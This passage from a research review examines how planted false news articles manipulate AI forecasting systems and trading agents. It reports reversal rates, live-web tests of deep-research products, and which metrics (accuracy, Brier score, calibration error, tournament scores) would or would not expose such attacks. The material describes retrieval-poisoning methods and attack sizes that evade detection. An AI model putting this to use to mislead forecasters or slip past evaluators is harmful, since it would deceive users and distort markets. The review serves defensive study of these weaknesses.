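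Zhang and Stadie tested whether variety matters by changing the articles instead of the searches. Using the best single-search design and 44 questions, they compared four reports of an invented event written from the same angle with four written from different angles. The search found at least one of the four articles in 25% of runs when they shared an angle, no better than with a single article, and in 59% when the angles differed.

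Extensive genuine coverage of a topic offers some protection against planted articles. Nineteen questions were about whether a price would be above a certain level on a given date. On these questions, the planted article reversed 88% of opposing forecasts when it was already in the input. But a single search found it only 5% of the time, because many genuine price reports in the archive ranked above it.

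The table shows the results when each system did its own searching. AIA Forecaster ran on the three main models, and the Grok system ran on Grok 4.20.

| | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search: found article | 17% | 23% | 33% | 28% |
| Single search: reversal rate | 33% | 16% | 31% | 30% |
| AIA Forecaster: found article | 88% | 88% | 98% | 89% |
| AIA Forecaster: reversal rate | 33% | 22% | 63% | 46% |
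| Grok system: found article | 90% | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Grok system: reversal rate | 41% | 26% | 74% | 57% |

On stocks, the single search and AIA Forecaster have the same reversal rate, 33%, for different reasons. The single search rarely found the planted article, and about 20% of its opposing forecasts reversed even when it didn't find it, so most of its reversals are ordinary variation between runs. AIA Forecaster usually found the article, and Zhang and Stadie attribute most of its reversals to the attack. On politics and economics, where forecasts vary less between runs, the systems that searched widely were clearly more vulnerable.

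A forecaster that searches only once can be just as exposed to planted articles if the search returns more results. Lu and Zhang's forecasters ran several queries per question, considered the top 20 results and retrieved 84% of the planted articles. This helps explain why one article reversed 56% of the forecasts that opposed it, even though the forecaster had to find it. The reversal rates with Zhang and Stadie's single search were 16% to 33%.

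### What averaging does to a false article

AIA Forecaster and the Grok system average many forecasts, which may protect them only partly. When the false article was placed in the first search result of every agent, AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of its stock forecasts that had opposed the article, compared with 80% for single-search systems using the same models.

Most of this improvement came before any averaging. The planted article made up one in five of the passages that a single-search forecaster read. An agent in the larger systems read much more real news, so the article was only one in about 22 of its passages. The article changed 60% of the single-search decisions and 39% of the individual agents' decisions. Averaging ten agents lowered that only slightly, to 34%.

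The agents' errors did not cancel out, because many of the agents had read the same false report. In one example, the Grok system made eight forecasts of how Disney's shares would move over five days. The average was a rise of 1.4%, and seven of the eight were positive. After Grok's own search found a fabricated report of a $2.5 billion fine from the US Federal Trade Commission, the average forecast was a fall of 2.4%, and seven of the eight were negative.

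The choice of underlying model affected the reversal rate more than the way the system combined its forecasts. Replacing the three main models with Grok 4.20 raised the rate from 54% to 96% in AIA Forecaster and from 60% to 93% in the Grok system. A single search with Grok 4.20 had a rate of 97%. Reading more genuine material reduces a false article's influence only if the model gives that material enough weight.

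AIA Forecaster's supervisor agent did little to correct the forecasts. It can replace the agents' average with its own forecast when it has high confidence, and it did so in 15 of 180 attacked runs in which the system ran its own searches. In 11 of those 15, it moved the forecast towards the outcome the planted article supported. The supervisor's own searches had also returned that article.

### Two fabrications that point in opposite directions

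Zhang and Stadie tested whether an attacker could make forecasts too uncertain to act on. For 41 of the stock questions, they added two fabricated articles to the input, one favourable to the stock and one unfavourable. They expected the model to predict a return close to zero.

The researchers counted forecasts too small for a user to act on, such as a predicted five-day return of less than 1.5% in either direction. These made up 68% of the forecasts made without an attack, 30% of those with one fabricated article and 31% of those with two. The second article did not bring the predictions back towards zero. With both articles, the median prediction was 1.9 times as large as without an attack.

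The attacker lost control of the forecasts' direction once the forecasters also saw an opposing article. With one article, 86% of forecasts moved in the direction it favoured, but with both, only 44% did. Appearing first gave an article an advantage of about 9 percentage points, but content mattered more than order.

One test on the chipmaker Texas Instruments used an invented $18.5 billion supply deal with Apple and an invented $2.3 billion antitrust suit. Without the false news, the model predicted that the share price would rise 0.6% over five days. With the deal listed first, it predicted a rise of 4.0%. With the suit first, it predicted a fall of 6.5%.

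The models' written rationales mentioned the conflict in 83% of forecasts with both articles, compared with 11% of forecasts with only one. But none of the 614 rationales hedged on the direction, and the forecasts were just as decisive whether or not the rationale mentioned the conflict.

This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it first appears. The system required the model to give a single percentage return, which left no good way to express a forecast of either a large rise or a large fall. The articles also implied opposite moves in the share price without contradicting each other on the facts. A company can sign a large contract and face a lawsuit in the same week, and an analyst who believed both reports could reasonably decide that one outweighed the other. The sensitivity to order is harder to defend. A similar test on yes/no questions would be more informative, because the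 model could express doubt with a probability closer to 0.5.

AIA Forecaster was a little more cautious with both articles than with one. With both, 61% of its forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 54% with one and 76% with neither. Its agents took different sides and their forecasts partly cancelled, so the attack could make the average look cautious even when few of the agents were.

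### From a frozen archive to the open web

Neither study published false news online. Lu and Zhang added their articles to a private copy of the archive, so they did not measure whether a real crawler would collect an article or how long that would take. Zhang and Stadie ruled out a live test because it would have meant putting false financial news on the open web.

Zhang and Stadie rebuilt AIA Forecaster and the Grok system from published descriptions and replaced their web search with archives of about 2,900 to 4,500 passages. Ten agents reading about 22 passages each would read about 220 in total, counting repeats. That could be a noticeable part of such a small archive, so the 90% figure might be too high for the open web. Lu and Zhang's result makes this less of a concern, because their forecasters retrieved most of the planted articles even though the 60 days of news available for a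 typical question would contain about 2 million articles. However, the planted articles may have been easier to find because the attacker wrote them with the question in mind and the forecasters used the question's text as one of their queries.

A frozen archive also leaves out evidence that could expose a false story. On the live web, an agent could look for the Disney fine on the regulator's website. Disney would probably deny the story within hours, and other news outlets would report the denial. This evidence helps only if the agent looks for it and the denial arrives before the forecast.

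*FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests AI systems on new questions about the future every day. An earlier version, from 2025, includes a small test of commercial products on the live web. In each of five cases, the researchers built a web page with false "breaking news" in support of an unlikely outcome. One page backed the candidate with the longest odds for second place in New York's mayoral election. The other cases concerned basketball, Formula 1, an esports tournament and a ceasefire.

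The researchers tested the pages on four "deep research" products, which search the web at length before answering. The products from OpenAI, ByteDance and Alibaba's Qwen team gave the false answer in all five cases, even though they had also retrieved other sources. Google's Gemini did not use the false page in its forecasts and refused to cite it even when prompted to visit it.

These cases test a different kind of attack. The pages were too new to appear in search results, so the user's question included a link and called the page breaking news. If a product is designed to rely on what its user says, that is some reason for it to accept the page. Unlike Zhang and Stadie's attacker, the researchers could also use the product's answer to revise a page after a failed attempt. The cases show that searching the live web doesn't automatically expose a false claim, and that products differed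 in how they handled one. But there were only five cases, with products from July 2025, so they cannot show how often current systems would fail.

### Trading agents

Trading agents read the same kinds of news as AI forecasters but decide whether to buy, sell or hold instead of giving a probability. Experiments on them show whether false news can change those decisions, but usually not how much it changed the underlying forecast.

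The largest experiment, reported in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), covered about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 US stocks, mainly with the older model GPT-4o-mini. Fabricated market information changed the decision in 62% of runs, compared with 14% for text that tried to give the agent new instructions. With no attack, none of 150 repeated runs differed from the original decision, so decisions rarely changed by chance. In a separate test with invented events, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the attacker intended.

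These rates depend heavily on the agent's circumstances. An invented panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold, but only 12% when it was about to buy. Each test covered one trading day, so the thousands of runs represent only 15 separate stock situations. Two short invented reports about company executives changed the decision in all 15, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

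Wang and Saxena found that signs of credibility strongly affected the agent's decisions. For some reports, removing a named source or an urgent label lowered the rate of changed decisions from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. This seems to conflict with Lu and Zhang's finding that publisher labels made no difference, but the two experiments used different models and changed different things. Wang and Saxena altered words inside a short report that the agent read directly. Lu and Zhang altered the publisher's name on a full article, which the system summarised before making a forecast. The name may have had little chance to influence the forecast, while the article's quotes and official-sounding details could remain in the summary. Lu and Zhang's experiment therefore shows that the label didn't affect the system as a whole, but not that signs of credibility have no effect on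 language models in general.

Subtler changes have smaller effects. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added slightly altered genuine news to a Bitcoin trading agent's news collection. The altered items made up 69% of what the agent retrieved, but only 27% of its decisions changed. This attacker had much more access than one who can only publish, since it learned from the agent's earlier decisions and could change part of the agent's instructions. Zhang and Stadie saw a similar pattern in stock forecasts, where a genuine article with one altered fact reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, compared with 74% for a wholly invented article.

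*TradeTrap* (2025) extends such tests beyond news to an agent's strategy, account records and execution of trades.

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, simulated 14 months of trading by a system that combined price forecasts with a language model's reading of headlines. They altered headlines on a single day in ways a human reader would not see. This lowered the system's total return by about 3% on average, and in the worst case it cut the annual return by 17.7 percentage points. The system still made money on average, so its owners would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

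## What accuracy, Brier score and calibration error showed in the false-news experiments

The two studies of planted news differ in how much the attack changed forecasters' scores. In Zhang and Stadie's study, a fabricated article left average accuracy on stock questions almost unchanged. In Lu and Zhang's, articles that opposed the clean forecast doubled the Brier score of the better-calibrated forecaster, from 0.184 to 0.372. Most of the difference comes from how often the attacker's side turned out to be right.

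### Accuracy on the stock questions

A stock forecast is accurate if it gets the direction of the return right. Zhang and Stadie placed one false article in the input of their single-search forecasters, then split the questions by whether the actual return matched the direction the article suggested.

| Stock questions | Number | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 183 | 47.9% | 52.2% |
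| Article's direction proved wrong | 87 | 50.4% | 14.9% |
| Article's direction proved right | 96 | 45.6% | 86.0% |

The article was right on 52.5% of the questions, and the attacked forecasters were right on 52.2%. They agreed with the article about 86% of the time whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy ended up close to the article's. If an article is right half the time and a forecaster is equally likely to agree with it either way, the forecaster will also be right half the time, no matter how often it agrees.

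The clean forecasts were also already close to chance, because short-term stock returns are very hard to predict, so accuracy had little room to fall. If a forecaster were normally right 70% of the time and its forecasts reversed at the rates in this experiment, an attacker whose chosen direction was right half the time would reduce its accuracy to about 52%, and anyone tracking accuracy would notice the drop. Accuracy stays level only if the attacker's direction is right about as often as the clean forecaster.

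The same pattern appeared on ForecastBench questions about 37 companies, each asked over 7 and 30 days. Overall accuracy went from 54.8% to 56.3%. Accuracy fell from 51.2% to 26.7% where the article was wrong and rose from 58.5% to 87.6% where it was right.

"Unchanged" is imprecise in both cases, because a real loss of a few points is possible. The 95% interval for the change runs from −3.2 to +11.9 percentage points on the main stock questions and from −7.6 to +10.9 on ForecastBench.

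Zhang and Stadie used accuracy and absolute error instead of the Brier score. Absolute error is the closest thing in their study to a proper score, since it equals the CRPS when the forecast is a single number. It rose by 0.27 percentage points, on returns of a few percent, because false articles tended to turn small predicted returns into large ones. When the predicted direction is right only half the time, large predictions produce larger errors than predictions near zero.

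The paper gives neither accuracy nor Brier scores for its prediction-market questions, but accuracy probably fell, because the attacker usually backed the less likely outcome. About 67% of clean forecasts opposed the attacker. Under attack, 74% of those reversed, and nearly all the forecasts that already agreed with the attacker stayed that way. If the outcome the attacker backed happened a quarter of the time, accuracy would drop from roughly 59% to 35%.

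### The Brier score on near-even questions

To see what a proper score such as the Brier score would add, suppose every clean forecast is 0.50 and this is the correct probability. An attacker moves each forecast by 0.15 towards the outcome it wants, to 0.65 for "yes" or 0.35 for "no". The altered forecast has a Brier score of 0.1225 if that outcome happens and 0.4225 if it doesn't, while the clean forecast scores 0.25 either way.

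| How often the attacker is right | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50% | 0.2500 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.3025 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.2725 | 0.15 |
| 57.5% | 57.5% | 0.2500 | 0.075 |
| 65% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0 |

(A forecast of exactly 0.50 has no side, so the table treats it as a coin toss.)

If the attacker is right half the time, accuracy does not detect the attack, but the Brier score worsens by 0.0225, the square of the 0.15 shift. The score improves if the attacker is right more than 57.5% of the time. This threshold is 0.5 plus half the shift, so an attacker who moved forecasts by 0.30 would have to be right more than 65% of the time to improve the score.

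Someone with inside knowledge of a company could do that. The article would still be made up, but the direction in which it pushed the forecast would carry real information. At 65% in this example, the attacked forecasts are perfectly calibrated and beat the clean ones on accuracy and Brier score.

An evaluator who has clean forecasts for comparison needs about 350 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.0225 rise in Brier score. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derive the same variance for the difference in Brier scores between AI agents and Polymarket prices in their benchmark. Their test looks for a difference in only one direction, so it would need about 275 questions here.

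If runs vary as much as Lu and Zhang found, the evaluator needs about 400 questions. Running each forecaster several times and averaging the results reduces that number, and the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) accounts for the number of repeated answers.

Even if Zhang and Stadie had asked for probabilities on their 183 stock questions, a Brier comparison could have reliably detected only shifts of about 0.21 or more. The real limit would be higher, because stocks tend to move together over the same two weeks.

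### Questions that mostly resolve "no"

Only 15% of the events in Lu and Zhang's questions happened, so an attacker who argued for "yes" was wrong 85% of the time. The table gives the Brier scores with five planted articles per question.

| Articles added | Qwen, standard | Qwen, strict | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.184 | 0.226 |
| Neutral | 0.272 | 0.227 | 0.252 |
| Supporting "yes" | 0.451 | 0.432 | 0.367 |
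| Supporting "no" | 0.217 | 0.177 | not tested |
| Opposing the clean forecast | 0.346 | 0.372 | not tested |

An evaluator could detect a rise from 0.184 to 0.432 with about 30 settled questions, even if they knew only the forecaster's usual average and had no clean forecasts for the same questions. Accuracy would have revealed this attack too, because 85% of the answers are "no" and a forecast that crosses to "yes" is therefore usually wrong.

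When the articles opposed the clean forecast, the attacker sometimes argued for "no". It was still wrong more often than right, because the forecasts it argued against were mostly on the correct side. The strict forecaster's Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have received by answering 0.5 every time.

Some of the damage did not depend on the articles taking a side. Neutral articles alone raised the strict forecaster's score from 0.184 to 0.227. That is 0.043 of the total rise of 0.188, which leaves 0.145 attributable to the opposing content.

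The forecasters were also weak to begin with. Always answering 0.15 would have given a Brier score of 0.127, better than any of theirs, and market prices scored 0.074. Searching for genuine news worsened the standard Qwen forecaster's Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250, although its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.707 to 0.722.

### False news that improved the score

Articles supporting "no" were as false as the others, but they improved the standard forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.217. Its clean forecasts were far too high, averaging 0.49, and the articles corrected part of that error. The strict forecaster's score also improved, from 0.184 to 0.177, though a change that small could be chance.

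The formula for a biased forecaster, δ² + 2bδ, predicts this. It is exact for a single question if b is the clean forecast minus the outcome. The published results give only average values of b, which are about 0.34 for the standard forecaster, 0.24 for the strict one and 0.33 for Hermes. Putting those averages into the formula gives the following changes in the Brier score.

| Forecaster | Articles | Average shift | Predicted change | Actual change |
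|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | neutral | +0.036 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Qwen, standard | "yes" | +0.215 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, standard | "no" | −0.097 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Qwen, strict | neutral | +0.070 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Qwen, strict | "yes" | +0.290 | +0.22 | +0.25 |
| Qwen, strict | "no" | −0.077 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Hermes | neutral | +0.029 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Hermes | "yes" | +0.157 | +0.13 | +0.14 |

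The predictions always have the right sign and are close for "yes" and neutral articles. For "no" articles they overstate the improvement, because an average shift doesn't reflect how much the individual shifts vary. For example, shifts of −0.2 and 0 average −0.1, whose square is 0.01, but the average of their squares is 0.02.

The width of Lu and Zhang's confidence interval suggests that shifts under the "no" attack had a standard deviation of just under 0.3. If so, the average of δ² was about 0.09 instead of 0.01, which on its own would have turned the predicted improvement into a slight worsening. The score still improved because the largest falls tended to come where the forecasts were furthest above the outcome, partly because a forecast of 0.9 can fall much further than a forecast of 0.1.

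Although the average was better, some individual forecasts were very bad. One question asked whether Denis Villeneuve's next film would be related to *Dune*. The standard forecaster gave a probability of 0.95 from genuine news and 0.15 after the "no" articles. The answer was yes, so the Brier score for that question rose from 0.0025 to 0.7225. An attacker who plays down every risk will be right most of the time on a question set where most events don't happen, but the few that do happen may be the ones users most needed to know about.

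An evaluator could easily mistake the improvement under the attack for a harmless one, because a change in forecasting method improved the score about as much. When Lu and Zhang had the standard forecaster consider each article separately and take the median, its score without the attack improved to 0.222.

### What happened to calibration error

Neither study gives the ECE of attacked forecasts, but Lu and Zhang's averages set a minimum for it, because the ECE is always at least as large as the gap between the average forecast and the overall frequency of events. For the clean forecasters, the ECE and this gap were almost equal (0.343 and 0.34 for the standard forecaster), so nearly all their calibration error came from forecasts that were too high.

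The "yes" articles raised the standard forecaster's average forecast to about 0.71, so its ECE must have been at least 0.55. By the same reasoning, it was at least 0.53 for the strict forecaster and 0.49 for Hermes. Any evaluator who checked calibration would have seen a serious problem.

The results for the "no" articles don't show whether calibration improved. The standard forecaster's average forecast fell to 0.39, so its ECE was at least 0.24, and its Brier score of 0.217 means its ECE was at most 0.47. The clean ECE of 0.343 is within that range.

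The closest direct measurement comes from *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested small language models on factual questions. The models received a genuine passage containing the answer and two invented passages supporting wrong answers. With only the genuine passage, Llama-3.1-8B's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09. Adding the invented passages raised it to between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on the order of the passages, while adding two irrelevant passages raised it only to about 0.16. The invented passages barely changed the models' stated confidence, so ECE rose mainly because more of their answers were wrong.

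Manipulation is easier to detect with expected calibration error (ECE) when the false passages concern settled facts than when they concern future events, because a false passage about a settled fact always supports a wrong answer, while a false article about the future may support an outcome that then happens.

### Which attacks show up in which score

Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 questions, half with a true probability of 0.3 and half with 0.7, and its forecasts match these probabilities when it is not under attack. The table compares four kinds of attack, using long-run averages.

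| Attack | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.210 | 0 |
| Gross: every 0.3 becomes 0.7, and every 0.7 becomes 0.3 | 30% | 0.370 | 0.40 |
| One-directional: every forecast rises by 0.1 | 70% | 0.220 | 0.10 |
| Targeted: 20 forecasts rise from 0.3 to 0.7 | 69.2% | 0.213 | 0.008 |
| Informed: every forecast moves by 0.1 towards the side of an attacker who is right 80% of the time | 70% | 0.170 | 0.15 |

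All three measures detect the gross attack. The ECE is best at detecting the one-directional attack, because chance alone would produce an ECE of only about 0.016 here. Without clean forecasts for comparison, an evaluator could attribute the 0.01 rise in the Brier score to chance. The ECE loses this advantage if the attack offsets an existing bias, as Lu and Zhang's "no" articles did on average.

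Slanted but genuine news can push forecasts in one direction while adding little to average error. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, studied 65 Polymarket questions about territory in the war in Ukraine. When English-language news and commentary pushed up a model's forecast that a place would be captured, the push was wrong 64% to 72% of the time, judged by later market prices. Yet the square of the average bias made up only 2% to 9% of the total error. They found the slant by checking upward and downward pushes separately.

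The informed attack improves the Brier score and leaves accuracy unchanged, but the forecasts are poorly calibrated. Events given 0.4 happen 63% of the time, and events given 0.6 happen 37% of the time. An evaluator who checked the individual bins would see that something was wrong, but not that someone had planted false news. If the attacker's shifts matched the strength of its information, as in the 65% row of the near-even example, the miscalibration would disappear.

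None of the averages reliably reveals the targeted attack, and this also holds for the shifts that Lu and Zhang measured. If articles opposing the strict forecaster had reached only 20 of the 500 questions, its Brier score would have risen by about 0.0075. The standard forecaster's clean score differed by more than four times that amount between Polymarket (0.242) and Metaculus (0.275) questions, so a modest change in the mix of questions could hide the attack.

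## Evidence from forecasting tournaments, markets and news feeds

The main public contests between AI forecasters and people are too small to reveal a moderate attack. In the best documented contest, someone could have moved every AI forecast by 0.2 and the results would not have reliably shown it. Outside these contests, people have moved prices with false news and tampered with the sources used to settle bets, but there appears to be no public record of a confirmed attack on a deployed AI forecaster.

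### What FutureEval could notice

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the FutureEval tournaments, in which AI forecasters ("bots") compete with each other and with professional human forecasters. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the January to April 2026 tournament. According to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of those questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts.

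To compare the two sides, Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another. On yes/no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bots' head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professional team's. With forecasts of 0.6 from the bots and 0.5 from the professionals, the bots gain 18 points if the event happens and lose 22 if it doesn't.

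In spring the bots averaged −1.25 points per question against the professionals, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals ahead by 0.26 points in summer. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time.

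These figures are enough to estimate how large an attack would have to be to show up in the contest results. The spring interval extends 3.62 points either side of the average, which for 99 questions implies a standard error of 1.82 points. The summer p-value of 0.935 implies that the 0.26-point gap was about 0.08 standard errors, so the standard error was about 3.2 points.

Suppose the two teams would be exactly equal without an attack, and the evaluator knows this. For an 80% chance of detecting the attack, it must cost the bots 2.80 standard errors, which is 5.1 points in spring and 8.9 in summer. If every question is a yes/no question with a true probability of 0.5, a shift of δ costs on average

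−50 ln(1 − 4δ²) points.

Setting this equal to 5.1 gives δ = 0.16, and setting it equal to 8.9 gives δ = 0.20.

But these answers are too optimistic, because the attack also adds noise to the scores. A forecast moved from 0.50 to 0.66 gains 28 points if the event happens and loses 39 if it doesn't. That is a standard deviation of 33 points per question, compared with 18 for the spring scores without an attack. With this noise included, the shift has to reach about 0.28 before the spring contest would reliably reveal it. A shift of that size lowers the average score by 18.8 points, with a standard error of 6.6. The threshold is a little lower for unlikely events, at about 0.21 if the true probability is 0.1 and the attacker pushes the forecast upward.

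The same calculation works for a single bot. GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, averaged 18.9 points against the other bots on 288 questions, with an interval from 15.2 to 22.6.

| Contest | Standard error | Smallest detectable shift, ignoring the attack's own noise | Including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots against professionals, spring | 1.82 points | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Bots against professionals, summer | 3.2 points | 0.20 | 0.29 |
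| GreeneiBot2 against its usual average | 1.89 points | 0.16 | 0.20 |

(The last figure for summer assumes about 100 questions. All the figures assume that the clean forecasts were correct and that the questions are independent, and they treat every question as a yes/no one.)

Small shifts are far below these limits. Moving every forecast by 0.05 would lower a bot's score by 0.5 points, less than the 0.64-point gap between the averages of the first and second bots in spring. The professionals' entire summer lead equals the loss from a uniform shift of about 0.04.

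Ordinary design choices affect scores more than that. Wilson reports that in summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while a team of the ten best scored −0.26. Changing the team's membership therefore had about the same effect as a uniform shift of 0.23. By contrast, eleven of Metaculus's own bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups, and Metaculus could not distinguish the differences in their scores from noise. Planted news exploits the search step, and if a contest's scores can't distinguish between honest search setups, they are unlikely to reveal a mildly corrupted one.

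Rankings are no steadier. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in another contest, the Metaculus Cup, one of Metaculus's bots ranked 37th of 51 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 42 in the autumn among the people who answered most of the questions.

An average near zero can also hide large differences on individual questions. In spring, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by bigger margins, so the two groups were almost even overall.

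### What ForecastBench could notice

ForecastBench, the source of the questions in Lu and Zhang's experiment, has far more AI entrants but less data from human forecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms and half from data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from the startup Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41). So were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p-values between 0.14 and 0.16).

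The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison is between improving machines and a fixed set of human forecasts. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the results from the public data as of 11 August 2026. By then 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had settled, and together these carry as much weight in the overall score as their 521 data questions. The underlying measure for market questions is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market price's, so a negative number means the forecaster beat the market.

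| | Brier score minus the market's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |
| Cassi AI | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |

Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of 0.0086 and 0.0089, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(0.0086² + 0.0089²) = 0.0124. If the two were equally good without an attack, an attack on Cassi's system would have to worsen its Brier score by 2.80 × 0.0124 = 0.035 to be detected reliably. A uniform shift of δ adds δ² to the Brier score, so the attack would have to shift every forecast by at least √0.035, or about 0.19. The attack's own noise raises this minimum shift further, as it did in FutureEval. As in any comparison with a rival, the attack may not show if the same false report also misleads the market's traders.

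The published leaderboard converts the scores to a Brier Index, defined in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 0.5 gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100. They originally described the index as strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that a nonlinear transformation does not preserve that property, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction. On a single question, the index equals 100 × (1 − absolute error). A forecaster who believes 0.7 then expects 58 points for saying 0.7 and 70 for saying 1, so averaging the index question by question would reward false confidence. The ForecastBench ranking avoids this because it averages the Brier scores before converting them.

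The index is also hard to monitor over time. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old and could not have changed. Dominus traces the fall to the benchmark's measure of average question difficulty, which rose by 37% as new questions settled. At these levels, shifting every forecast by 0.14 would also lower the index by 4.7 points.

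### Why a clean baseline is hard to find

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often test a forecaster on past questions and restrict its search to pages from before the forecast date, but later information can still get through. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran searches for 393 settled Metaculus questions with Google's date filter set to the day each question opened. They collected 38,879 pages and had a language model rate how much each one revealed about the outcome. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The model's ratings matched those of human annotators 76% of the time, so these percentages are approximate.

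Some leaks are hard to filter out. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 had entries up to 2023. An article from 2016 had no leak in its text, but a sidebar on the page showed a headline about a launch in December 2023. A long timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran showed no war, which suggested the answer to a question about whether there would be one.

El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast the answers to 93 yes/no questions using documents they supplied. Its Brier score was 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.108 with pages containing strong leaks. They chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so leaks would improve the average score less over all questions. A developer who measured 0.108 in a test like this and then saw 0.242 in live use might well suspect sabotage, because shifting every correct forecast by 0.37 would be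 expected to raise the Brier score by about the same amount.

Leaks can also make an attack look weaker than it is. If a search returns both a planted article and a page that reveals the outcome, the forecaster may ignore the planted article because it has seen the outcome, which it could not do in live use.

Paleka and colleagues point out another fault in back-tests, which is that a past question can give away its answer simply by being in the test. If someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the question could be graded by 2025 only if the answer was "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset that Halawi and colleagues used had settled early in this way. A forecaster could answer these questions without any news, so an experiment that planted false news about them might find no effect.

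Search engines also rank old pages using what people later found important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which the pandemic made famous a year later. A planted story in a back-test may therefore compete with genuine articles that would have ranked much lower at the time. A language model's training data may also include information about events after its stated cutoff, so developers can safely assume only that it contains nothing about what happened after the model's release.

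Scores can also mislead when many questions depend on the same event, and this affects live contests as well. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who guesses the winner of a 50-50 election and answers every political question as if the guess were certain. Half the time this produces an excellent score. An attacker could have the same effect with one false story that bears on many questions. If the story moves a hundred forecasts from a correct 0.5 to 0.9, and all of them depend on the same election, the average Brier score will be either 0.01 or 0.81. With a score of 0.01, the attacked forecaster would probably top the leaderboard.

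### False company news that moved prices

Markets offer better evidence than tournaments that false reports can get into trusted news channels. In May 2015, someone used the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public filing system to announce a fake takeover bid for the cosmetics company Avon. The supposed buyer, "PTG Capital Partners", offered $18.75 a share, nearly three times the market price. Avon's shares rose as much as 20% before the company said it had received no such offer. The commission later charged a trader in Bulgaria over the filing.

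In September 2021, the press-release service GlobeNewswire distributed a false announcement that Walmart would accept the cryptocurrency litecoin. Some news organisations and the Litecoin Foundation's official account repeated it. Litecoin's price rose by about 30% and fell back soon after Walmart denied the story.

As far as is known, neither case involved an AI forecaster, but both show that the access Zhang and Stadie gave their attacker is realistic. The false text appeared in an official database in one case and on a commercial newswire in the other, both places where a careful reader would look for confirmation. The corrections came quickly because many people were watching and both companies had a reason to respond, but a forecaster that searched an archive later might still have found the original release. A rumour about a small company or an obscure election might go uncorrected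 for much longer.

### How long a pushed price lasts

AI forecasters can use a prediction-market price as an input as well as a benchmark. ForecastBench shows its entrants the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus compares runs in which ForecastBench's own baseline models did and did not see that price. Their typical Brier Index on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and repeating the price would have scored 70.9. For one anonymous entrant, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. This doesn't prove copying, but anyone who could push the price might move such forecasts without writing any false articles.

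Early field experiments suggested that attempts to manipulate betting markets would not have a lasting effect. For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them shortly before the race. On average, other bettors did not follow the temporary change in the odds. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made random trades in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange for election bets, during the 2000 US presidential campaign. Prices moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels.

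A much larger experiment found longer-lasting effects. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi, in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), traded in a random direction in 817 markets on Manifold, where people bet mainly with play money. The effect on prices faded over time but was still visible after 60 days. It was smaller in markets with more traders, more trading, or an outside source of probabilities for comparison.

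The studies are compatible. Traders can profit by correcting a wrong price, so it disappears quickly if enough of them are looking. Manifold has thousands of small markets that few people watch, and the reward for correcting them is slight. ForecastBench draws some of its questions from Manifold, so a price distortion that lasted 60 days could easily persist through the ten days between the price that entrants see and their forecast.

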